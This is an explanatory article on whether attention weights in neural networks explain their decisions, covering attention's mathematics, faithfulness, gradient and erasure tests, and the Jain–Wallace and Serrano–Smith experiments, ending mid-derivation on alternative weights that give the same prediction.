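# Using attention to identify the representations that drive a neural network's decisions

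## What is attention, and what would it mean for it to explain a decision?

Attention is a component of a neural network that combines several vectors into one by taking a weighted average. The network computes new weights for each input, so a translation system can draw mostly on one source word when producing the first word of its output and mostly on another when producing the second. Nearly all large language models contain many layers of attention.

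Each item gets one attention weight. The weights are never negative and sum to 1, so they are easy to display as a heatmap, with shading over a sentence or a picture. Reading the heatmap as an explanation of why the network produced its output, as many people do, combines several different claims that each need their own evidence.

### The weighted average

The form of attention in use today goes back to machine translation, where Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, introduced it to get around a bottleneck. Neural translation systems of the time had two halves. An encoder took in the source sentence word by word and squeezed it into a single vector of fixed length, and a decoder produced the translation from that vector. Quality dropped steeply on long sentences. Bahdanau and colleagues kept one vector for every source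 word instead (they called these vectors annotations) and gave the decoder a fresh weighted average of them before each output word. For output word i and source word j:

- score: eᵢⱼ = a(sᵢ₋₁, hⱼ)
- weight: αᵢⱼ = exp(eᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(eᵢₖ)
- average: cᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ hⱼ

Here hⱼ is the annotation of source word j, sᵢ₋₁ is the decoder's internal state just before it produces word i, and a is a small neural network trained jointly with the rest of the model. The formula for the weight is the softmax function, which turns any list of scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. The training data don't label which source word matches which output word, so the network learns the weights only by learning to predict the translation. For models trained on English-French sentence pairs of up to 50 words, the change raised BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 17.82 to 26.75.

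Three years later Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, dropped the word-by-word processing and built a translation network, the transformer, around attention. A transformer first cuts its text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, and looks up a learned vector for each one, its embedding. It adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. An attention computation then multiplies the vectors by three learned matrices. This yields a query for the position that is to receive information, and a key and a value for every position that might supply it:

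- score: sⱼ = q·kⱼ / √d
- weight: αⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)
- output: Σⱼ αⱼ vⱼ

The dot product q·kⱼ multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results, and d is the number of entries in each vector. In the 2014 model, the annotation hⱼ helped set the weight and was also the vector being averaged. The transformer instead uses two vectors, a key that helps set the weight and a value that goes into the sum.

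If a query has 64 entries and its dot products with the keys of three tokens are 16, 8 and 0, dividing by √64 = 8 gives scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| Token | Score | exp(score) | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| first | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| second | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| third | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

If the three values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the output is 0.67 × (1, 0) + 0.24 × (0, 1) + 0.09 × (1, 1), or about (0.76, 0.33).

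Without the division by 8, the first token would get a weight of 0.9997 and the other two almost nothing. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that weights this extreme make the gradient too small for training to work well. The divisor is √d because, in the simple case where the entries of q and k are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so its typical size grows as √d.

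Because the weights are shares, each token's weight depends on the other tokens' scores as well as its own. If the third token's score rises from 0 to 2, the first token's weight falls from 0.67 to 0.42, even though its key, its value and the query are unchanged. So a token can have a lower weight in one sentence than in another only because the other tokens are different.

One set of weights per layer was too few, since a single average blurs different kinds of information. Vaswani and colleagues ran eight attention computations, called heads, in parallel in each layer, each with its own query, key and value matrices. Their encoder and decoder had six layers each. Every position in the encoder can attend to, or put weight on, every other. In the decoder, a mask sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, so no prediction can use the words that come after it. Most current language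 models keep only the decoder.

### What the weights fall on

An attention weight multiplies a vector inside the network, and that vector rarely represents only one input word. How much other information it contains depends on the encoder that produced it.

A recurrent encoder processes the sentence in order and computes each state from the current word and the previous state. Bahdanau and colleagues ran one such encoder forwards and another backwards and joined their states, so each annotation summarizes the words on both sides, with most detail about the nearby ones. Convolutional encoders compute each vector from a fixed window of neighbours, and stacking layers widens the window. In a transformer, attention itself combines information across positions, and any position can draw on any other (subject to the mask) within a single layer. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*,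 also tried an encoder that transforms each word's embedding separately. A weight on position 5 concerns word 5 alone only if the encoder keeps words separate in this way. In the other encoders, the weights fall on contextual representations, which are vectors that already contain information from other positions.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how this information builds up in a transformer. At each position the network keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which is the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer's attention heads take information from the stream at one position and add it to the stream at another. The layer's feed-forward part (also called an MLP) then transforms the information at each position without drawing on other positions. In GPT-3, a 2020 language model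 with 96 layers, a head in the last layer attends to vectors that 95 layers have already added to.

Some of what accumulates there is higher-order, meaning that it represents a combination of inputs, such as a phrase, a grammatical role or a topic. The simplest case is a word that the tokenizer has split. According to *From Tokens to Words* (2024), a language model reassembles two-token words in two stages. First, the second token attends strongly to the first in layers 2 and 3, and this attention then declines quickly. Feed-forward layers then retrieve a representation of the whole word at the position of the final token.

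High attention between the pieces of a split word does not prove that attention joins them. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) gives causal evidence from activation patching, which replaces an internal value with its value from a run on another input. Patching had no effect before layer 1, because until then the second position held only its own token. Patching the attention output of layer 1 closed 50.8 percent of the gap between the two runs for split words, compared with 6.2 percent for ordinary pairs such as "the cat" and "a cat".

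Suppose a tokenizer splits "unhappy" into "un" and "happy", and a head in a later layer puts a weight of 0.67 on the second position. A heatmap will shade "happy", even though the vector at that position represents "unhappy".

On a larger scale, attention in deep layers can likewise gather much of a sentence's meaning into one token, often the last. *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations* (2025) notes this effect, but also reports that it is only partial: the representations of translated sentences matched better when averaged over all tokens than when taken from the last token alone. Tracing a deep layer's attention weights back to input words therefore requires a method beyond reading the weights themselves.

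### How heatmaps came to count as explanations

Bahdanau and colleagues published some of the first attention heatmaps, drawing the weights as a grey-scale grid with the English words along one axis and the French words along the other. French renders "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", and the grid shows the weight on "Area" for "zone", then moving backwards through the English phrase. They read such grids as showing which source positions "were considered more important" for each output word. This reading is fairly natural in translation, since anyone who knows both languages can check whether the weights pair up the right words.

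The habit soon spread to tasks without that check. In *Show, Attend and Tell*, Xu, Ba and colleagues (2015) trained a network to write captions for photographs. A convolutional network turned each picture into a 14 × 14 grid of 512-entry vectors, and the captioning network computed 196 new weights, one per vector, for every word. To display the weights, they enlarged the grid of weights by a factor of 16 and blurred it. They described the result as "an extra layer of interpretability" and reported that the bright regions matched human intuition very strongly. When a caption was wrong, such as one about a woman holding a clock, they used the maps to guess at the cause. They also mentioned that neighbouring vectors depend on heavily overlapping areas of the image, so a bright patch does not show which pixels its vector depends on.

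In medicine, Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016), in *RETAIN*, built a model to predict heart failure from health records. Their dataset covered 263,683 patients and about 14 million visits. They took the visits with the largest attention weights to be the influential ones. Papers that cite RETAIN as an example of explanation by attention tend to leave out how much work went into making that reading defensible. Choi and colleagues saw that recurrence underneath an attention layer obscures what the weights refer to. They therefore confined the recurrence to the part of the network that computes the weights, and let the weights multiply a plain linear embedding of each visit. For a single diagnosis or drug, numbered k, in visit j, they calculated a contribution:

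ω = αⱼ · W(βⱼ ⊙ Eₖ) · xⱼₖ

Here αⱼ is the weight on the visit, βⱼ is a second set of weights on the individual entries of the visit's embedding, Eₖ is the embedding of the diagnosis, W is the output matrix, xⱼₖ is the recorded value, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Because the attention weight is one factor among several, a large αⱼ can go with a contribution that is near zero or negative. The formula also holds α and β fixed, although both come from recurrent networks that process the same visits. It therefore misses any influence a diagnosis has through changing those weights.

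In 2017, Vaswani and colleagues listed more interpretable models as a possible "side benefit" of attention. Two years later, Jain and Wallace wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had formally tested the assumption that attention makes models more interpretable. Later tests did not settle the question. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) still describes the use of attention weights as evidence of the mechanism behind a model's behaviour as contested, and notes that the earlier tests mostly used encoder models that classify text rather than models that generate it.

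### Three readings of a large weight

Part of the disagreement comes from what people take a large weight to show. One of the translations by Bahdanau and colleagues turns "the man" into "l'homme". French has several words for "the", and the choice among "le", "la", "les" and "l'" depends on the noun that follows. When the model produced "l'", it put weight on both "the" and "man". Three different conclusions could follow from the weight on "man":

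- The input word "man" was important to the output.
- The internal vector at the position of "man" was important to the output.
- The pattern shows part of the algorithm the model runs: to translate an article, it fetches information from the noun that follows.

Most heatmaps suggest the claim about the input word. Jain and Wallace describe the assumption that words with high attention weights "are responsible for model outputs". The test is to change or delete the word and run the whole network again.

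To test the claim about the internal vector, *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) leaves the sentence unchanged and erases the vector just before the attention layer combines it with the others. This can give a different answer from deleting the word itself. Deleting "man" from the sentence removes its information from every annotation, but if only the annotation at its position is erased, the neighbouring annotations may still carry enough information to get the article right. In that case, the word matters a great deal even though the vector at its position hardly does. In the "unhappy" example, by contrast, much of the importance of the vector at "happy" comes from a different token.

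The claim about the algorithm concerns what a head does over many inputs. Elhage and colleagues show that a head performs two separable operations. The query and key matrices determine which positions the head takes information from, and the value and output matrices determine what information it moves and how that information enters the receiving position. An attention pattern shows only the result of the query-key operation, so it can show that the decoder takes information from the noun, but not whether that information is gender, number, the first letter or all of these. A correct account of a head can also fail to explain a particular output, for instance when another head supplies the same information.

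Bastings and Filippova (2020) make a similar distinction in *The elephant in the interpretability room*. They consider the role of attention inside a network a good subject for research. But if a developer wants to know which input words mattered, they see no reason to use attention, because other methods follow the entire path from input to output, while an attention weight describes one point along it. They also ask why anyone who validates attention weights by comparing them with gradients doesn't just use the gradients. This objection is strong against the claim about input words but much weaker against the claim about the algorithm, because a score for each input word does not show which component retrieved which information from which position.

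### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it correctly represents what the model's output depended on. It is plausible if people find it convincing. An explanation can be one without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, consider it dangerous to confuse them. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will act on it.

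They also imagine a system whose heatmaps highlight random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because highlighted punctuation would warn them of an error, yet none of the heatmaps would accurately explain the model's decisions. So neither users' approval nor their performance can establish faithfulness. The match with human intuition reported by Xu and colleagues is evidence of plausibility, but it does not show whether the captions depended on the bright regions.

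Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heatmap as a claim that some parts of the input mattered more than others. This claim can be tested, because erasing the highlighted parts should change the output, while erasing the rest should leave it much the same. This approach assumes that each part contributes independently of the others, which is often untrue of language. For example, "good" pushes a film review towards a negative verdict in the phrase "not good", but would push it towards a positive one without "not". A heatmap gives "good" a single shade of colour, which can't show that its effect depends on "not".

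Perfect faithfulness is probably out of reach. An explanation simple enough for a person to understand leaves out most of what the network computed, so someone who looks hard enough will always find an input on which it fails. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) likewise hold that whether attention explains a decision depends on the definition of explanation, and that attention weights offer one of possibly several explanations.

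### Gradients, leave-one-out and ablation

To judge whether attention weights are faithful, researchers need another measure of what the output depended on. They mostly use three, all of which can be inaccurate.

The gradient of the output with respect to a word's embedding measures how fast the output would change if that embedding changed slightly. Bastings and Filippova call this sensitivity and distinguish it from saliency, the word's actual effect on the prediction. Multiplying the gradient by the input gives an estimate of saliency. For example, if the output is 3x and x = 0, the gradient is 3, so the output is sensitive to x, but gradient times input is 0 because x contributes nothing to the output.

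Leave-one-out removes one word, runs the network again and records the difference:

importance of word i = f(x) − f(x without word i)

Removing each word of an n-word sentence in turn and comparing the outputs with the original takes n + 1 runs. But a sentence with a missing word may be unlike anything in the training data, so the output can shift because the input is strange, even if the word was unimportant.

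Gradients and leave-one-out can both miss inputs that matter when those inputs are redundant. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a small network whose output is a + b, capped at 1. When both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 leaves the output at 1, so leave-one-out scores both at zero. A tiny change to either input also has no effect, so both gradients are zero. Yet setting both inputs to 0 lowers the output to 0. The same could happen with a film review that contains both "dreadful" and "unwatchable". Shrikumar and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing the input with a reference input. With a reference of a = b = 0, each input receives a score of 0.5. However, the scores depend on the choice of reference, and text has no obvious neutral one.

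Ablation removes a component inside the network, such as an attention head, by replacing its output with zeros, with its average over a dataset, or with its output on another input. It can therefore test claims about internal vectors and heads, which deleting words cannot isolate. However, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes self-repair, in which later components adjust to the loss and the behaviour partly survives. The measurement then understates how important the missing component was. It can also misidentify what the component did.

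Some of this repair comes from backup heads, which look unimportant until the heads they back up are removed. The method in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) finds them by removing the primary heads first, then ranking the remaining heads by how much their own ablation effect has grown. The method recovered the previously documented backup heads in GPT-2, a small language model, on a well-studied task where the model must complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. It also worked on eight models outside the GPT-2 family. A head that shows little effect when ablated alone may therefore be idle, or it may have a backup that compensates for its removal.

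## Do the most attended items matter most to the prediction?

In mid-2019, two teams independently published the first formal tests of whether a prediction depends most on the items with the largest attention weights. Jain and Wallace compared the weights with gradients and leave-one-out scores for the input words. Serrano and Smith, in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, erased vectors at the attention layer and recorded whether the prediction changed. Both teams worked mainly on text classifiers with recurrent encoders, which transformers have since largely replaced. These classifiers are easier to test than a transformer because the network takes a single weighted average at the final attention layer and predicts the label from it, so each item has only one weight.

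### Comparing attention with gradients and leave-one-out

Jain and Wallace used seven classification datasets, four question-answering tasks and one task that involved judging whether one sentence implies another. The texts ranged from single sentences from film reviews, averaging 19 words, to hospital discharge summaries of about 2,000 words. Their main encoder was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that processes the text once in each direction. For comparison, they also trained models with an "averaging" encoder, which processes each word separately.

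Each word in a text then received three scores:

- its attention weight
- the size of the gradient of the output with respect to that word, with all attention weights held fixed
- its leave-one-out score

To compare two sets of scores, they used Kendall's τ, which depends only on how each set ranks the words. It takes every possible pair of words and checks whether both rankings put the pair in the same order. With C pairs in the same order, D in opposite orders and no ties:

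τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Suppose attention ranks the words of "a truly dreadful film" as dreadful, truly, film, a, while the gradients rank them as dreadful, film, truly, a. The rankings agree on the order of five of the six pairs of words, so τ = (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. A τ of 0.40 means the two rankings agree on 70 percent of pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

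The table gives the average τ between attention and each of the other measures. Where a task has two classes with different averages, the table gives both.

| Task | Gradient, BiLSTM | Gradient, averaging encoder | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentiment of review sentences (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| Sentiment of whole reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
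| Baseball or hockey (20 Newsgroups) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Type of anemia, from discharge summaries | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

In the BiLSTM, attention and gradients ordered about 70 percent of word pairs the same way on SST, but only 54 to 57 percent on 20 Newsgroups. Statistical significance is a poor guide to how closely the two agree. The correlation was significant for every anemia summary, but those texts are so long that even a modest correlation is significant.

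The high figures for the averaging encoder somewhat overstate the contrast with the BiLSTM. In the averaging network, with the attention weights held fixed, a word's gradient is its attention weight multiplied by a term for how strongly the output depends on that word's vector, so gradient and attention agree to some extent by construction. Leave-one-out doesn't have this problem, because deleting a word lets all the attention weights change. Its correlation with attention was still higher with the averaging encoder than with the BiLSTM, by about 0.375 on average.

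### How much a low correlation proves

A low τ counts against attention only if the measure it is compared with is reliable. Jain and Wallace did not treat gradients or leave-one-out as ground truth, and they conceded that how strong the correlation "should" be is subjective. They mainly defended the comparison by showing that the two measures correlated better with each other than either did with attention, by more than 0.2 on average. If gradients and leave-one-out were mostly noise, they would not correlate that well. But both can miss redundant words, so some of their correlation could come from missing the same ones.

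The choice of τ also matters, because it weights a pair of irrelevant words as heavily as a pair of decisive ones. Most words in a long text have so little effect on the label that their order is close to arbitrary. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this but replied that such noise should lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out scores just as much, which it didn't. Noise therefore can't be the whole explanation, but attention and gradients may still agree on the few highest-ranked words, a possibility Jain and Wallace themselves raised.

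Some evidence suggests that the most attended items do matter most to the prediction. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, called τ misleading for this reason and used Pearson correlation, which compares the scores themselves and so depends mostly on the largest ones. In their own LSTM models, the average correlation between attention and gradients was 0.71 on SST and 0.72 on 20 Newsgroups, the dataset where Jain and Wallace had found almost no agreement. But it was only 0.43 on Amazon reviews and 0.19 on pairs of questions that might be paraphrases. So the near-zero τ on 20 Newsgroups probably exaggerates the disagreement, but agreement is unreliable with a recurrent encoder by either metric.

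20 Newsgroups is also a weak test because the model barely needs its attention weights for this task, which leaves them little to explain. When Wiegreffe and Pinter forced a BiLSTM to give every position the same weight, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms) fell only from 0.942 to 0.934. The anemia task is a fairer test because equal weights lowered F1 more, from 0.938 to 0.899, but τ was still only a little above 0.4 there.

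Wiegreffe and Pinter, the best-known critics of Jain and Wallace's 2019 paper, found its correlation experiments "convincing". They criticized a separate set of experiments, in which Jain and Wallace substituted other attention weights and got nearly the same prediction.

Later work questioned whether attention should be judged by its agreement with other attribution methods. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) compared five attribution methods on DistilBERT, a small transformer. They included LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the text, and DeepLIFT, the method by Shrikumar and colleagues that compares an input with a reference. The methods' average rank correlation (τ) was 0.15 on a task about whether one sentence implies another and 0.003 on pairs of questions from the website Quora. If the established methods barely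 agree, it is unclear which of them attention ought to match. *Order in the Court* (2021) argues that rank correlation is an objective test only where the true ranking is known. The low agreement is a serious problem for Jain and Wallace's experiment when it is repeated on transformers, but less so for their original result, because Neely and colleagues found substantially more agreement among the methods on a BiLSTM.

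### Erasing the most attended item

Serrano and Smith avoided the need for a second importance measure in their simplest experiment. They intervened on the attention layer of a trained classifier:

1. Run the model as usual and record the probability it gives each class.
2. Set the attention weight of the chosen item to zero.
3. Divide the remaining weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
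4. Compute the new weighted average and run only the final classification layer on it.
5. Compare the new class probabilities with the original ones, and check whether the most probable class has changed.

Without the third step, the average would shrink towards zero, and the classification layer would receive a kind of vector that didn't occur in training. The encoder doesn't run again, so the experiment tests the importance of the internal vector, not the word.

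In the earlier example with weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, erasing the first item raises the other two weights to 0.73 and 0.27. The output moves from (0.76, 0.33) to (0.27, 1.00). In general, if c is the original average and item i has weight αᵢ and vector hᵢ, erasing it changes the average by

αᵢ / (1 − αᵢ) × (c − hᵢ)

A large weight makes the first factor large, but erasing the item still barely changes the average if the second factor, the difference between the average and the erased vector, is small. Even a large change in the average doesn't change the label if it is in a direction that doesn't affect the classification layer's output.

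Serrano and Smith trained 24 models, combining four datasets with two architectures and three types of encoder. One dataset contains questions from Yahoo Answers in ten topics. The others contain reviews from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp, which the models sorted by star rating into five or ten classes. In the hierarchical architecture, a first attention layer combines words into sentence vectors and a second combines those into a document vector. The flat architecture has one attention layer over all the words. Serrano and Smith always erased items at the last attention layer, so an item is a sentence in the hierarchical models and a word position in the flat ones.

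For each text, they erased the item with the highest weight and, separately, another item picked at random. The table gives the results for the hierarchical models with recurrent encoders, as percentages of test texts.

| Dataset | Only the top item changed the decision | Only the random item did | Both did | Neither did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yahoo Answers | 8.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 89.6 |
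| IMDB | 12.2 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 84.2 |
| Amazon | 7.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 87.1 |
| Yelp | 8.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 87.7 |

Attention clearly carries some information about importance. One test compared erasing the most attended item with erasing a random one. When only one of the two erasures changed the decision, the item responsible was the most attended one about three to nine times as often as the random one. Erasing the most attended item also nearly always changed the class probabilities more, and in most of the exceptions the two items had similar attention weights.

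But in 84 to 90 percent of texts, neither erasure changed the decision. Serrano and Smith found this surprising, because these models usually distribute their attention over ten or fewer sentences. Even when the top item's weight exceeded the random item's by 0.4, the two erasures often had almost equally small effects on the probabilities. For most texts, the label stayed the same without the most attended sentence, even though a heatmap with only that sentence dark would suggest that the label depends on it.

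### Erasing items until the decision changes

The decision may depend on several highly weighted items together. Serrano and Smith tested this by erasing items from highest to lowest attention weight until the decision changed. If attention ranks items well, erasing only a few of the top items should change the decision.

Ideally, we would judge whether a set of items is small by comparing it with the smallest set whose removal changes the decision. But a text with n items has 2ⁿ possible sets, far too many to try. The paper instead looked for smaller sets using three other rankings, which were random, based on the gradient, and based on the gradient multiplied by the attention weight. The gradient measures how fast the winning class's probability would rise if the item's attention weight rose slightly.

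Attention often beat the random ranking but did much worse than the gradient-based ones. In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures than attention to change the decision for over half of the test texts. In all 16, texts on which the gradient ranking needed fewer erasures outnumbered those on which attention needed fewer by at least 1.6 to 1.

The gradient's advantage over attention came from sets of items rather than from the top item. In 14 of the 24 models Serrano and Smith tested, erasing only the gradient's top item changed fewer decisions than erasing only attention's. Ranking items by the product of gradient and weight did better than attention alone in all 24. This makes sense because the weight measures how much of a vector enters the average, the gradient measures how much the decision depends on having more of it, and an item needs both to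 affect the decision.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to attention. The gradient ranking puts the items that support the current decision first and those that count against it last, but attention weights have no sign. If a mostly favourable review contains one damning sentence, the model may rightly give that sentence a large weight, and erasing it will make the model more confident in its favourable verdict. The test then counts the sentence's high attention ranking as an error, even though the sentence influenced the probabilities. Serrano and Smith list among their limitations that attention might identify what pushes the output towards any class, which a test based on changes to the winning class can't detect. Their result shows that attention is a poor guide to the smallest set of items whose removal would change a decision, but not that it is a poor guide to influence.

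The number of erasures needed to change a decision is harder to dismiss. In flat models with recurrent encoders, attention covers as many as several hundred words, but softmax usually concentrates the weight on a few of them. Under every ranking tested, the decision often changed only after many words with tiny weights had also been erased. In those cases, even a perfect ranking would give an explanation too long for a person to use.

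### Why the encoder matters

Serrano and Smith suspected that recurrence was the cause. A recurrent encoder can copy the signal from one informative word into the vectors at many other positions. If "dreadful" determines the rating and forty later vectors also carry some of its signal, erasing the vector at "dreadful" leaves that signal in the other forty.

The models differed in how much context each word's representation could include. A recurrent encoder can carry information across the whole text, while a convolutional encoder mixes each word only with its two neighbours on either side. Models with no encoder apply attention directly to separate word embeddings. In the flat models, decisions changed after far fewer erasures with the convolutional encoder than with the recurrent one, and after fewer still with no encoder. Without an encoder, attention ranked items about as well as gradients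 did, or better. In the hierarchical models, the recurrent and convolutional encoders differed much less, probably because a sentence and its neighbours already make up much of a short text.

Part of the improvement without an encoder is unrelated to attention. Random erasures also changed decisions sooner in most of these models, especially on Amazon reviews, so their decisions were easier to change in general. The models were also less accurate. On Yelp, the flat model's accuracy fell from 62.3 percent with a recurrent encoder to 58.2 percent with none. The evidence in attention's favour is its improvement relative to the gradient ranking, because decisions that are easier to change would change sooner under both rankings.

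Mohankumar and colleagues measured the spreading directly by computing the cosine similarity between each of an LSTM's vectors and the average of all the vectors for that text. A value of 1 means all the vectors point the same way. The similarity was between 0.43 and 0.77 for the LSTMs, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors in random directions. In the erasure formula, when all the vectors are close to c, the difference c − hᵢ is small for every item, so the weights hardly matter.

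They then trained LSTMs with a penalty for similar vectors. Accuracy stayed within about 8 percent of the original, in relative terms, and erasing items in order of attention generally changed the decision much sooner than in ordinary LSTMs. This is better evidence than the comparison between encoders, because the network stays recurrent and only the training changes how similar its vectors are. Attention also moved to different words. On Yelp reviews, the ordinary LSTM put 28.6 percent of its attention on punctuation, which made up 11.0 percent of the tokens, while the LSTM trained with the penalty put 3.1 percent there. Although a full stop doesn't describe a restaurant, a recurrent network's vector at that position can summarize the sentence before it.

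Jain and Wallace likewise suspected that recurrence caused the low correlations they had found.

### Redundant evidence

Recurrence copies information inside the network, and the text itself can also repeat information. Serrano and Smith give the example of a question about sport in which several sentences each reveal the topic, so erasing any one of them doesn't change the label. Some of the 84 to 90 percent of texts in which neither erasure changed the decision must be like this, and these texts don't show that the top item was unimportant.

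An experiment outside attention research suggests how large this effect can be. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) asked four current models questions about long documents, such as company reports, in which a number from a chart often reappears in the text. They took the questions each model had answered correctly and hid the place that the benchmark lists as the source of the answer. Where the document contained another copy of the fact, 76 to 94 percent of the answers stayed correct. After they hid every copy they knew of, 20 to 53 percent did. A single erasure would therefore have missed the fact's importance for 41 to 56 percent of the answers, depending on the model. The samples were small (25 to 32 questions per model), but the drop was large in all four models.

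Yuan and colleagues point out that erasing one copy of a fact shows whether that copy was necessary, and erasing all of them shows whether the answer depended on the fact. Neither test shows which copy the model used. Similarly, if two sentences carry the same evidence and the model gives most of its attention to one, the heatmap may correctly show where the evidence came from, even though removing that sentence would not change the prediction.

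Redundancy doesn't so easily explain away attention's poor results when many items are erased. If the model had given high weights to all the copies, erasing items from the top of the ranking would have removed them together, and the decision would have changed early. It often changed late, so enough evidence for the decision must have remained at positions with low weights. In recurrent models, much of that evidence may be copies the encoder made of words near the top of the ranking. We can't tell from a position's weight whether it is unimportant or holds a spare copy.

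### What follows for words and for vectors

The evidence from recurrent models is mostly against treating a large attention weight as a sign that the input word was important. Attention and the other measures agreed on the order of word pairs more often than chance, but usually not by much, and neither noise in τ nor flaws in gradients fully explains the weak agreement. The Pearson correlations suggest that the largest weights may match the other measures better than the full ranking does, but how much better varies a great deal between tasks. Inferring importance from a large weight is much safer when the encoder keeps words separate. Confidence in a heatmap over words should therefore depend first on how much the network has mixed the words before the attention layer.

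The claim that the internal vector was important holds up better, but only in a weak form. The most attended vector is more likely to affect the decision than one picked at random. However, a large weight doesn't show that the decision needed that vector, and the few largest weights often don't identify a set of vectors it needed. These limits apply even though Serrano and Smith tested attention on the easier task of ranking the vectors it directly multiplies. They also tested only classifiers, where a change of label is rare and informative. In translation or open-ended text generation, almost any erasure might change the next word, so using their test there would first require a way to decide which changes are large enough to count.

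## Does attention still explain a prediction when other weights would give the same one?

Besides reporting a weak correlation between attention and other measures of importance, Jain and Wallace showed in 2019 that different attention weights can give the same prediction. One of their BiLSTM classifiers gave a scathing film review a score of 0.01, where 0 is fully negative, and attended mainly to the word "waste". They then constructed a set of weights that fell mainly on the word "was" and left the rest of the network unchanged, and the score was still 0.01. Heatmaps of the two sets of weights would attribute the same prediction to different words, so they argued that it is misleading to present either heatmap as the reason for the prediction.

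### Shuffling the weights

Jain and Wallace first tried random alternatives. For each text, they kept the encoder's vectors, reassigned the attention weights to positions in a random order and computed the prediction again. They repeated this 100 times and took the median change in the output, measured by total variation distance:

TVD(y, y′) = ½ Σᵢ |yᵢ − yᵢ′|

Here yᵢ and yᵢ′ are the probabilities of class i before and after the shuffle. If a classifier's prediction moves from 90 percent positive and 10 percent negative to 89 and 11, the distance is 0.01.

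For the film review, the median change in output was 0.006. Shuffling the attention weights can't do much when they are nearly equal, so the informative cases are texts in which one word gets a large share of the attention. The output hardly changed in many of those too.

The main exception was a task in which the model decides from a hospital discharge summary whether a patient has diabetes. When the model had predicted diabetes, shuffling changed the output a great deal. Jain and Wallace suspected that a few tokens are very reliable signs of the disease, so the prediction changes sharply when the weight moves off them. A summary of a patient without diabetes has no such tokens, and where the weight goes matters much less.

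### Searching for the most different weights

In their other experiment, Jain and Wallace used an optimizer to find weights as different as possible from the model's own, while allowing the output to move by no more than 0.01. For question answering they allowed 0.05, because small shifts across many possible answers add up. They measured the difference between two sets of weights by Jensen–Shannon divergence:

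- m = (α + α′) / 2
- KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)
- JSD(α, α′) = ½ KL(α ‖ m) + ½ KL(α′ ‖ m)

The divergence is 0 for identical weights. It reaches its maximum, ln 2 (about 0.69), when the two sets put their weight on entirely different items.

For many texts, the optimizer found weights close to that maximum. Concentrated attention did little to prevent this, as the divergence was only slightly lower when the model's largest weight was higher. Diabetes was again the exception, because the alternative weights stayed close to the original ones when the model had predicted the disease, though they differed greatly when it had not.

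### Why such weights exist

Some of this follows from counting. An attention layer turns n weights into an output with d entries. If we add a change δ to the weights, the output stays the same when two conditions hold:

- Σᵢ δᵢ = 0, so the weights still sum to 1
- Σᵢ δᵢvᵢ = 0, so the changes cancel in the values

The condition on the values gives d equations, one per entry. Requiring the changes in the weights to sum to zero adds one more, for d + 1 equations in n unknowns. Whenever n is greater than d + 1, these equations have a nonzero solution, and any multiple of it is also a solution. Softmax weights are all positive, so adding a small enough nonzero multiple to them keeps them positive and gives a different valid set of weights with exactly the same output.

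The smallest case has three items with values 1, 2 and 3. The changes to the attention weights that leave the weighted sum the same are multiples of (1, −2, 1), which move weight from the middle item to the two outer ones in equal amounts, or back.

| Weights | Output | Divergence from the first row |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | 2 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 2 | 0.27 |
| (0, 1, 0) | 2 | 0.16 |

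The last two rows have no item in common, so the divergence between them is the full 0.69. (Softmax never gives a weight of exactly 0, but it can come as close as we like.)

The same example shows a limit on how much the weights can change. To get an output of 2.9, the third item must have a weight of at least 0.9, because the other items have values of at most 2. Large changes to the weights can leave the output the same only if other items can replace the lost contribution.

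The condition n > d + 1 might seem to protect short texts. The review sentences in SST are short, and each encoder vector has well over 100 entries. But a binary classifier's last layer reduces the averaged vector to one score:

score = θ · Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ = Σᵢ αᵢ(θ · hᵢ)

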